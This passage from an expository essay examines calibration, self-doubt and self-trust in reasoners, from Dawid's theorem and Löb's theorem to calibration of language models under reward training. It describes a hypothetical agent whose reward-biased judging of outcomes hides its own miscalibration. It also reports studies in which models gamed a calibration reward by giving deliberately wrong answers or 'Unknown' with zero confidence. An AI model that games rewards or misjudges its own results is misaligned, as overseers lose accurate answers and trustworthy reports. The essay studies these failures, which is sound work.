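Checking only the days on which the forecaster gave about 30 percent is a test of ordinary calibration. He is equally sure that he will pass the test on days that follow rain, or on any other selection of this kind.

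The proof starts from the difference between outcome and forecast on each selected day. Whatever has happened before, the forecaster expects this difference to be zero on average. Divide the first difference by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on, and add the results. The variance of the total can never exceed

¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.41.

A standard theorem on sums of this kind then implies that the total converges to a finite value with probability 1. That can happen only if the plain average of the differences tends to zero. The proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, so it shows what he expects to happen, which may differ from what actually happens.

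Other statisticians had suggested that a forecaster with a poor record should correct himself. If it rained on only 20 percent of the days for which he forecast 30 percent, he should treat his next forecast of 30 percent as 20 percent. Dawid objects that this is incoherent because it gives one event two different probabilities. The forecaster had already seen his record when he arrived at 30 percent, so the record is not new evidence that could justify the change.

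A coherent forecaster can still learn from outcomes, because ordinary updating may serve as recalibration. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r successes in n trials, his next forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the project agent reasoned this way, thirty successes in a hundred projects would bring its forecast to 0.30. The misspecified agent, which considers only rates between 0.60 and 0.90, would settle at 0.60 and remain certain throughout that its forecasts would match the frequencies.

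The result troubled Dawid because he thought no one should give zero probability to a serious possibility such as poor calibration. He recommended that people modify or discard their own probabilities when their predictions clearly conflict with reality, as users of a computer system for medical diagnosis would. He acknowledged that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees it would work better. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's paper, was less worried. He found it reasonable to believe that in the infinitely distant future one will have learned everything about the weather except what is truly random. He also pointed out that no finite record contradicts a claim about the limit, and that the theorem assumes a forecaster with a perfect memory and a planned response to every possible discovery.

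### Is the certainty arrogant?

Dawid doubted that any coherent set of probabilities could be calibrated whatever happened, but he didn't rule it out. In 1985, Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. He imagined weather that depends on the forecast. When the forecaster gives rain a probability x of up to ½, the real chance is x + ½, and when x is higher, the real chance is 1 − x. It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and on 24 percent of the days with a 76 percent forecast. The forecast never equals the real chance, so for every forecaster there is some possible world in which he is badly calibrated.

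Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that failing to become calibrated is, in one sense, the normal case. He imagines two players who take turns adding stretches of snowy and snowless days to an endless record. On her turns, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability is below ½, and she keeps going until the average error on one kind of day is at least 0.25. Whatever the first player does, the forecaster never becomes calibrated on the resulting record. The sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated therefore form a meagre set, which is a set that the second player can always keep the record out of. Mathematicians often treat meagre sets as negligibly small.

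*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, argues that Bayesianism has a serious defect as an account of rationality. Someone facing a hard problem might choose the best method she can find and still think nature could be unkind enough to defeat it. This seems sensible, but on certain problems a Bayesian can't think both things, because she has to give failure a probability of zero, even when she knows that most of the possibilities, in the topological sense, would defeat her.

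One reply, which Elga (2015) gives in *Bayesian humility*, is that the theorems behind the charge assume countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians don't accept the rule as a requirement of rationality, so they are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. Dawid also assumed the rule, but he believed that his general conclusion, suitably interpreted, would hold without it.

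Cisewski and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022), argue instead that the topological standard is self-defeating, because an agent that met it would need extreme opinions in advance about matters such as how observed frequencies behave in the long run. They suggest judging modesty by whether people with rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can settle their disputes. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several classes of problems, but not for every problem in sufficiently complex classes.

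*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that the worry largely disappears if one considers a very large but finite number of observations, where an agent doesn't have to be certain of success. But for the project agent, assigning failure a very small probability may be almost as bad as assigning it zero. The figure of less than one in a billion for the medians uses only the ordinary rules for finitely many events, so it holds whether or not one accepts countable additivity. An agent may therefore be unsure of its success in the infinite long run and still give almost no probability to a bad record over its next hundred forecasts.

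### Doubting one's current credence

People do doubt their own judgment, and often should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. It seems she should become less confident and check her work, though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

Her doubt is hard to express as a coherent set of credences. Roy Sorensen calls someone an anti-expert about a proposition if she believes it when it's false or fails to believe it when it's true. A consistent person who knows exactly what she believes can't think this of herself. If she believes that the patient has an embolism, she can't also think that her belief is false. The same is true of degrees of belief. If the project agent knows that its credence in success is 0.76, it gives a probability of exactly 0.24 to "I have credence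 0.76 and the project will fail." It can't give a higher probability to being wrong without lowering its credence in success.

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) prove limits on how far someone can reasonably consider herself an anti-expert, meaning someone who is mistaken about a subject. They argue that evidence of an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, calls for a very different response from evidence of an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that someone with strong evidence of her anti-expertise should change her belief and conclude only that she *was* an anti-expert. The entry's objection is that a fault in her past self gives her no reason to revise her current beliefs. If she avoids incoherence by never attributing the fault to her present self, she either revises without a reason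 or doesn't revise. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) argues that real people, unlike ideal reasoners, can sometimes become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

A second way to describe the doctor's doubt uses conditional probability. The synchronic reflection principle, which some philosophers call Self-Respect, requires that

P(q | P(q) = x) = x.

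In other words, given that her credence in q is now x, her credence in q should be x. Bas van Fraassen's original version concerned the credence a person will have in the future. The exhausted doctor can't violate the present-tense version if she is coherent and knows exactly what her credence is, although she seems to violate it when she thinks an embolism is less likely than her own confidence suggests. The condition P(q) = x already has probability 1 for her, so conditioning on it doesn't change her credence in q.

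The doctor could instead ask what an ideally rational doctor with the same evidence would believe, and adopt that credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she can do this coherently, even with perfect knowledge of her own beliefs, because she is comparing her credences with the ideal doctor's. However, she has to work out what the ideal doctor would think, and even an ideal doctor might be unsure that she is ideal. If reward has shaped how the project agent weighs evidence, the agent may imagine an ideal reasoner who also arrives at 0.76.

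### Treating a credence as an instrument reading

In *Second Guessing*, Roush offers a rule for cases like that of an eyewitness who is 95 percent sure that John is the murderer, and then learns from psychologists that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush argues that Self-Respect seems obvious because people read it as saying that merely having a credence is no reason to change it. She accepts that claim but rejects the stronger principle that the witness should stay 95 percent sure whatever she learns about her own reliability.

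Roush's rule uses the calibration curve, with PR again standing for objective probability:

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z.

Her argument has two steps. First, if q has an objective probability of z whenever the witness has credence n in it, and she does have credence n, then q has an objective probability of z. Second, according to David Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's credence in something should equal what she takes its objective probability to be. So a witness who is 95 percent sure should lower her credence to 0.70 if such witnesses turn out to be right 70 percent of the time, and raise it if they turn out to be underconfident.

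The project agent could apply the rule if it learned that projects it rates at 0.76 succeed 30 percent of the time. If it were sure of this, it would go straight to 0.30. If it gave this an 80 percent chance of being true, and otherwise thought its forecasts were sound, a simple weighted average would give

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.76 = 0.39.

That is below its break-even point of 0.50, so it would stop funding the projects. It would reach that point by assigning the bad news a probability of only about 57 percent.

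Dawid's forecaster can't coherently recalibrate his probabilities, but Roush's rule allows recalibration because it assumes less self-knowledge. Dawid's forecaster works out each probability from information he has, so he knows exactly what it is, and it already takes his record into account. Roush argues that a person has to find out what her credences are, as she would any other fact, and that rationality doesn't require her to know them perfectly. If she is even slightly uncertain what her credence is, she can coherently doubt it.

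Roush expects the rule to help only if the person has sound beliefs about her own reliability. If reward led the project agent to think that its 0.76 forecasts come true 74 percent of the time, the rule would lower its credence only from 0.76 to 0.74, and the agent would keep funding.

### Systems that reason by proof

Some theoretical agents accept a statement only if they can prove it from a fixed set of axioms. Like agents that have credences, they have trouble vouching for themselves, even though another reasoner can check every step of their proofs. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if a computer could list its axioms and it includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

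Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. Let □P be the arithmetical statement that the system T can prove P. An agent that fully trusted T would want to prove □P → P for every P, meaning that whatever T can prove is true. Löb showed that T can prove □P → P only if it can already prove P. The proof is short. Suppose T proves □P → P. Gödel's methods provide a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → P).

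1. If T can prove L, it can also prove □L → P. It can also prove □L, because T can check its own proof of L. Combining the two, it can prove P. All this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves □L → □P.
2. Since T also proves □P → P, it proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
4. From □L and □L → P, T proves P.

Gödel's theorem follows when P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" then means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove its own consistency only if it can prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

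This matters for an agent that must rely on its own later conclusions. Such an agent might plan to act tomorrow on whatever it has proved safe by then. To justify the plan today, it would like to show that anything it proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem prevents it from showing this within the same system, except for actions it can already prove safe. Researchers who study idealized agents call this the Löbian obstacle. A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, but then the agent has to trust the stronger system.

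An agent can, however, find an inconsistency from the inside. Any contradiction has a proof of finite length, so an agent that checked every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach it. In the early 1900s, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's system of logic using only the system's own principles. If there is no contradiction, the search never ends, and it never rules out a contradiction in some longer proof. A proof of consistency from T itself would not reassure the agent either, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

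Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. If T is consistent, then adding the false axiom "T is inconsistent" produces another consistent system, by Gödel's theorem. An agent using this system could search forever without finding a contradiction, while believing that one exists.

Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, allows more self-trust than proofs alone because it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. As a separate process gradually proves theorems, the prices change so that no trading strategy a computer could run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices had a simple, persistent bias that the proofs kept exposing, a trader could exploit it, so the bias can't last.

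Such a system comes to trust itself in two ways. First, it becomes nearly certain that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any length set by a computable rule, even if that length grows very quickly over time. Its probability that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction stays below 1, so this does not conflict with Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Second, it comes to satisfy an approximate reflection principle about its future probabilities. Its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above p, is at least about p.

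These guarantees apply only in the limit, so at any given time the prices may be badly wrong. The guarantees also depend on the theorem-proving process that determines which tickets pay. If reward could change what that process reports, the system would learn to predict the altered reports and would come to trust those predictions too.

### Doubting a part by means of the rest

These results don't prevent an agent from discovering that one of its faculties is corrupt. They concern its total credence, after it has taken everything into account, and a faculty's output can be just one of the things it takes into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Socrates was sure he didn't know what virtue was but trusted his methods for finding out. His doubt was coherent because he could still reason with those methods.

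Suppose the project agent has a forecasting faculty that rates a certain kind of project at 0.76. The rest of the agent gives a 90 percent chance to the faculty being sound and a 10 percent chance to its being inflated, in which case the true rate is 0.30. The agent's total credence in success is then

0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.71.

The agent funds ten projects, and three succeed. Each success is 0.39 times as likely if the faculty is inflated as if it is sound, and each failure is 2.9 times as likely. Together, the ten results are about 110 times as likely if the faculty is inflated. The agent's probability that the faculty is inflated rises from 10 percent to 92 percent, and its overall probability that the next project will succeed falls to 33 percent.

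The agent was coherent throughout. Before the projects, it expected 0.71 to score better than any other number, and afterward it expected 0.33 to. It could suspect that one source of its total credence was wrong without having to think that the total credence itself was wrong. It also didn't need the kind of recalibration Dawid objects to, because its credences took its suspicion of the faculty into account from the start.

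The initial suspicion can be small. If the agent had given corruption a one-in-a-thousand chance, ten projects would have raised this to 10 percent, and another ten with the same results would have raised it to 92 percent. But if it had given corruption no chance at all, no number of failures would have raised that probability. As Oakes's result implies, no list of suspected faults can protect an agent against every way of being wrong.

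The method also relies on the part of the agent that reads the results. Suppose that part shares the pull toward reward and counts four of the seven failures as successes because the projects "nearly worked". The agent would then count seven successes in ten and lower its probability that the faculty is inflated from 10 percent to 0.4 percent, even though seven of the projects had failed.

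## Checking predictions against outcomes

The project agent can't find its error by consulting its credences alone, but it can compare them with what happens. It writes down each forecast before it knows the outcome, groups forecasts with similar probabilities, and calculates how often the events in each group occurred. Plotting these frequencies against the forecast probabilities gives an estimate of its calibration curve.

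*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock's findings from comparing pundits' forecasts with outcomes. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak scenarios that came true 12 percent of the time. Either group could have found its error by checking its old forecasts against what happened, without knowing why it expected good or bad news.

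### Measuring the gap

Researchers who study language models often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, sort a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) |a_m − c_m|,

where N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in group m, c_m is their average confidence and a_m is the fraction that are correct. Suppose the project agent gives 0.76 to fifty projects, of which 15 succeed, and 0.20 to another fifty, of which 10 succeed. The first group is off by 0.46 and the second by nothing, so the expected calibration error is 0.23.

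The squared-error score contains more information. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, explain that its average over many forecasts, B, is the sum of a calibration score K and a refinement score R:

B = K + R.

K is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency in its group. R is the average variance of the outcomes within each group, which is f(1 − f) for a group with frequency f. If the project agent gives 0.76 to every project and 30% succeed, K is 0.46², or 0.212, and R is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.210. They add up to its actual loss of 0.422. The agent would eliminate K by switching to 0.30, but it would have to learn to tell which projects will succeed to reduce R.

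The agent can eliminate K without understanding what went wrong. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when it made the same forecast, its squared error falls by at least K in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. The project agent would act on the recorded success rate of projects it had forecast at 0.76, rather than on 0.76 itself. Dawid considered this kind of recalibration incoherent, but it would help even an agent whose model leaves out the true success rate.

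Foster and Hart (2026) extend the idea to decisions in *Proper Calibeating*. If the score measures a decision-maker's loss, the calibration score is exactly the extra loss from acting on the forecasts instead of on the frequencies in each group. The project agent loses 20 per project this way. If it had instead raised a credence from 0.10 to 0.40, it would have lost nothing, because it wouldn't have funded the project either way. Foster and Hart also prove that a forecasting method that is calibrated under squared error is calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, so it avoids this kind of loss in any repeated decision with bounded stakes.

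### How many outcomes it takes

As before, an outcome favors 0.30 over 0.76 by a factor of 0.39 for a success and 2.9 for a failure. If the true rate is 0.30, the natural logarithm of this factor averages

0.30 ln(0.30/0.76) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.24) ≈ 0.47.

Each outcome therefore gives about 0.47 nats of evidence against the belief, where a nat is the unit of evidence measured with natural logarithms. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, so an agent that began by thinking the two rates equally likely would reach those odds after about ten outcomes.

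Luck can delay this. The chance that six or more of the ten projects will succeed is about one in twenty, and the results would then favor 0.76. With twenty projects, the chance of a misleading result falls to about one in sixty. If 0.76 were right, three or fewer successes in ten would occur only about three times in a thousand, so that record should make the agent doubt 0.76 even if it has no other rate in mind.

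The calculation assumes the outcomes are independent. If all ten projects need the same permit and fail together when a regulator refuses it, the ten failures count as one, and the evidence against 0.76 is only 2.9 to 1. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that coherent forecasters who learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast always expect to be calibrated. Without this feedback, they expect it only if they regard the events as independent. An agent that issues a hundred forecasts at once may therefore get a terrible record from one piece of bad luck. An agent also gets no evidence from projects it declines and never sees tried.

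### When the agent judges the outcomes

Now suppose that the agent decides for itself which projects succeeded, and counts a fraction m of the failures as successes. The success rate in its records is then

0.30 + 0.70m.

If m is 0.66, the recorded success rate is 0.76, which matches the agent's prediction, so the agent passes the test. Collecting more outcomes only makes it more confident, and it would find no mistake however often it checked its arithmetic.

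With a smaller bias, the agent can still detect that its forecast is wrong, but it will correct the forecast to the wrong value. If the agent counts a third of its failures as successes, its recorded success rate will be 0.53, and it will need about 38 outcomes, instead of ten, to reach odds of 100 to 1 against its forecast of 0.76. The corrected forecast of 0.53 will still be above the break-even point of 0.50, so the agent will keep funding every project. It will do so whenever it miscounts more than 29 percent of its failures.

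A good record may therefore mean that the forecasts are accurate, or that the forecasts and the judgments share a bias. To tell which, the agent needs outcomes that leave little room for interpretation. It could define success before it starts, for example as a payment of 100 within two years, and it could check its bank balance. Out of 100 projects, 76 real successes would bring in 7,600, while 30 would bring in 3,000. The bank's figures provide an outside check if the agent can't influence them.

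### Passing without knowledge

Even with accurate outcome data, a calibrated forecaster can know almost nothing. Foster and Hart imagine weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on rainy days and 0 percent on dry ones, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a squared error of 0 and the second has a squared error of 0.25, all of it in the refinement score. A third forecaster who said 75 percent on rainy days and 25 percent on dry ones would be badly calibrated but would separate the days perfectly, with a squared error of only 0.06.

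In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee being calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Their 2011 survey includes a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster uses only round probabilities, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

Suppose the opponent has to reveal the probabilities with which she will choose each day's weather. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain, round it and be almost perfectly calibrated over a long game. Because this works against any strategy the opponent could reveal, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that the forecaster has a single randomized strategy that keeps the expected calibration score just as low when the opponent reveals nothing.

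The forecasts have to be random. Any fixed rule fails against Oakes's imaginary weather because that weather depends on the forecast. An opponent who doesn't know which number the forecaster will draw can't make the weather depend on it.

The economist Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to other tests. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it with 95 percent probability. Then a forecaster who doesn't know them can use a randomized method to pass with at least the same probability, whatever the outcomes. These methods work because the forecaster designs them for the test. A calibrated record is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge if the agent's training rewarded calibration than if the agent formed its beliefs for some other purpose.

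### Testing on chosen subsets

Under Dawid's theorem, a tester can choose which days to check, and so can find errors that cancel out in the overall record. Foster and Vohra give the example of two dry days followed by two rainy days, repeated forever, with a 50 percent chance of rain forecast every day. The forecaster is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days, and on even-numbered days, but not on days that follow two dry days, when it always rains.

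The most useful subset for a corrupted agent to check is the questions on which it has something to gain. Suppose the project agent assigns a 0.76 probability of success to each of 200 projects, of which 50 are its own and 150 belong to a rival whose success it would dislike. Fifteen of its own projects succeed, and so do 137 of the rival's. The total is 152 of 200, or 76 percent, so the agent seems perfectly calibrated. If it checked the two groups separately, it would find success rates of 30 percent for its own projects and 91 percent for the rival's.

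An agent could routinely check its forecasts for corruption by recording, with each one, how much it would gain or lose if the event happened. Random error should be unrelated to this stake, whereas corruption should make forecasts too high when the agent stands to gain a lot and too low when it stands to lose. The test isn't conclusive, because the agent may also be ignorant about the events it would gain most from. But it can separate corruption from random error, which the overall calibration curve can't do.

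Even if calibration is checked on more subsets, an ignorant forecaster can still pass. Foster and Vohra report that for any list of selection rules, even an infinite one that includes every rule a computer could apply, some forecasting method passes on all of them. A test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart works better because it compares forecasters. Each must be calibrated on the days picked out by the other's forecasts. The forecaster who always says 50 percent would fail against the one who knows the pattern, because it always rains when the better forecaster says 100 percent. Foster and Vohra explain that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass this test. To use it, an agent needs a second forecaster who doesn't share its bias.

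### Language models before and after reward training

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of questions whose answers they already know, so the scoring doesn't depend on the model's own judgment. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues reported that larger models were calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They also asked each model for the probability that one of its own answers was true, and found that accuracy was higher on the questions where this probability was above one half.

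These models had learned mainly by predicting text, and that training encourages calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that if a model consistently gave too much probability to texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its prediction loss. Training should therefore remove the error if the model is flexible enough. They reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

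Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the change as they trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was solving more problems. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer, and it is the same for a confident mistake as for a hesitant one.

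Damani and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a squared-error penalty to the reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an answer and then stated its confidence q. It received

1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for an incorrect one.

They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, with these expected calibration errors:

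| Training | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a prompt to analyze its uncertainty | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration, without the analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration, with the analysis | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward barely changed accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for the model rewarded only for correctness). Asking the correctness-only model to reflect on its uncertainty improved calibration a little, but scoring confidence against outcomes during training improved it much more. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

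The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which implies that it claimed nearly 100 percent confidence in almost every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers were more informative on HotpotQA, where a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 72 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, the figure was 52 percent, close to chance. Reward training can therefore leave a model with better information about its reliability than its stated confidence reflects, though not in every subject.

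### When a model games the calibration reward

A reward for calibration can itself distort what a model does. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct, and it states this probability as its confidence. With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, it can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it gains by giving the best answer it can. If the reward consisted of the squared-error penalty alone, the model could expect −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.30. It could do better by giving an answer that it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence, since the penalty would then be zero.

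Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to do this. When they trained a small Qwen model with the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. They also tried combining a reward for correctness with twice the usual penalty. This makes the expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model gains by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA, the model trained this way answered 53 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones correctly, compared with 63 and 21 percent for a model rewarded only for correctness. Models that gamed the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

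The double penalty made little difference on one set of mathematics problems, but on another the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. With the ordinary penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness. A model that answers every question wrong and reports no confidence in its answers can have a perfect calibration score, so the score means little without the model's accuracy.

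Ma and colleagues argue that even a sound reward that combines correctness and calibration creates a conflict. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, changes that improve its accuracy also tend to raise its confidence, which worsens calibration. They therefore used correctness to train the model's reasoning and calibration to train only its statement of confidence, so that the reward for answers would not directly shape that statement. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced the calibration error from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy improved about as much as with ordinary training. In the same tests, the method of Damani and colleagues was 4.3 percent less accurate.

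### Why grading rewards guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models also encourage overconfidence. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

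They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

points if it answers, which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.90 requires a penalty of 9. The project agent already faces such a rule, with a penalty of 1, because it gains 50 when a project succeeds and loses 50 when it fails.

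Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each answered 4,326 factual questions with instructions that made the penalty for errors clear. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 75 percent sure would have scored above zero.

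Guessing no longer improved a model's expected score under these instructions, so that scoring rule can't explain why the models still guessed too often. They may have overestimated their chances of being right, or they may have kept a habit of answering that earlier training had rewarded. The scores don't show which explanation is correct, and only the first involves a false belief.

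## How a false model keeps away from the evidence against it

An agent can question its model without a long record of forecasts by measuring how much each outcome surprises it and checking whether that is more than it expected. This works well if the outcomes that contradict the model reach the agent. But the model affects what the agent notices, what it does and how it explains its results, so a false model can prevent evidence against it from building up.

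### Surprise as an alarm

A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened. For the project agent, a success has a surprise of 0.27 and a failure has a surprise of 1.43. If its estimated success rate of 0.76 were right, its surprise would average 0.55. At the true success rate of 0.30, it averages 1.08. The agent doesn't need to know the true rate to notice that it is about twice as surprised as it should be.

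High surprise alone is a poor reason to drop a model, because improbable things happen all the time. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) point out in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* that any particular sequence of a thousand coin tosses is extremely unlikely. But people doubt the coin only when another explanation fits much better, as it would after a thousand heads. A safer test therefore compares the model with a rival using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model.

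### Evidence the agent ignores

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues ask when a person with a false model will notice that it is false. In their framework, she reasons correctly from whatever she notices, but she gives the truth no probability and ignores information that her model treats as useless. Let n_t be everything she has noticed by time t, π her model and λ the correct one. Her model is attentionally unstable if there is some chance that the ratio

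P(n_t | π) / P(n_t | λ)

gets arbitrarily close to zero as time passes. Otherwise it is attentionally stable. They consider only errors that she would discover if she paid attention to everything.

Their main example is a person who often takes a cold medicine. Suppose 60 percent of colds clear up quickly with or without it, but she is certain that only 20 percent do without it. A quick recovery is worth 10 to her, and the medicine costs 2. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that 60 percent clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4 per cold, and keeps buying it. In fact it has no effect, so she loses 2 each time.

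The evidence against her belief is easy to find. In the model, she can see how an acquaintance recovers without the medicine, and about twelve of his colds would typically favor the true recovery rate of 60 percent over the 20 percent she believes by a factor of 100. But she doesn't keep count, because she thinks she already knows the rate. If she were unsure whether it was 20 or 50 percent, she would have a reason to count, because at 50 percent the medicine wouldn't be worth its price. That uncertainty would make her safer even though both figures are wrong, because counting could show her the error.

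Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily help an agent notice that her model is false. She pays attention to information according to how useful she thinks it is, and she can think it useless however much her error harms her. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for any false model of the kind they study, there is some decision problem in which the error is both harmful and stable. Giving her a complete archive of past outcomes doesn't help either, because she sees no reason to consult it. If she can delegate her decisions to an algorithm that applies her own model, she may not need to look at any outcomes.

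Models that leave out something important tend to be more stable than models that draw needless distinctions. Suppose the project agent believed that projects started in spring succeed more often. It would record the season of each project, and from those records it would eventually learn that season made no difference. If it instead overlooked a factor that did matter, such as whether it had a stake in the project, it would have no reason to make the comparison that would reveal its mistake.

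This also explains why newcomers sometimes find errors that experts miss, even when they start with the same false belief. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a shopkeeper who correctly believes that demand is low but is wrong about the best price in that case. A consultant shares her mistake about prices but doesn't know whether demand is high or low. He studies the sales figures to find out and discovers that they fit neither possibility. The shopkeeper already knows that demand is low, so she never studies the figures. An agent could imitate the consultant by treating something it is sure of as an open question and collecting the evidence needed to settle it.

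Sometimes an agent finds an error while keeping track of something else. If the project agent is certain of its 0.76, it has no reason to count successes, but it still needs to know whether it can afford the next project. After a hundred projects, its bank balance would be about 4,600 lower than it expected. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make a similar point about a bagel seller who has to report his profits for tax. He will probably notice if he misjudges sales at the price he charges, but he may never notice that a different price would earn more.

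The framework exaggerates how completely people can ignore things, as its authors acknowledge. But one striking event rarely refutes a model, and the patterns that would refute it usually appear only when someone keeps count. The errors the framework describes can also occur without a motive. Reward could make them worse if it made the agent feel certain about questions that the agent would benefit from checking.

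### Evidence the agent never produces

An attentive agent can still learn only from outcomes that occur, and these depend on what it does. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that acts on one model while comparing it with a rival. Each model has parameters, whose possible settings ω start with probabilities π₀(ω). If q(y | a, ω) is the probability of outcome y after action a, the model's likelihood is

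ℓ = Σ π₀(ω) ∏ q(y | a, ω),

where the product runs over everything that has happened so far. The agent switches when the rival's likelihood divided by the current model's exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1. It can switch back by the same rule. It never experiments just to find out which model is better.

A model persists against a rival if the agent has some chance of eventually settling on it for good. Ba calls a model globally robust if, with suitable starting probabilities, it persists against every possible rival, including the true model. The main theorem is that a model is globally robust if and only if it has a "p-absorbing" self-confirming equilibrium.

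In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs correctly predict the results of those actions but may be completely wrong about the results of others. The equilibrium is "p-absorbing" if an agent that used only this model would have some chance of eventually taking only the equilibrium actions. An equilibrium can fail to be p-absorbing if the agent is indifferent between two actions. In one of Ba's examples, the agent keeps returning to an action outside the equilibrium because of small fluctuations in its beliefs.

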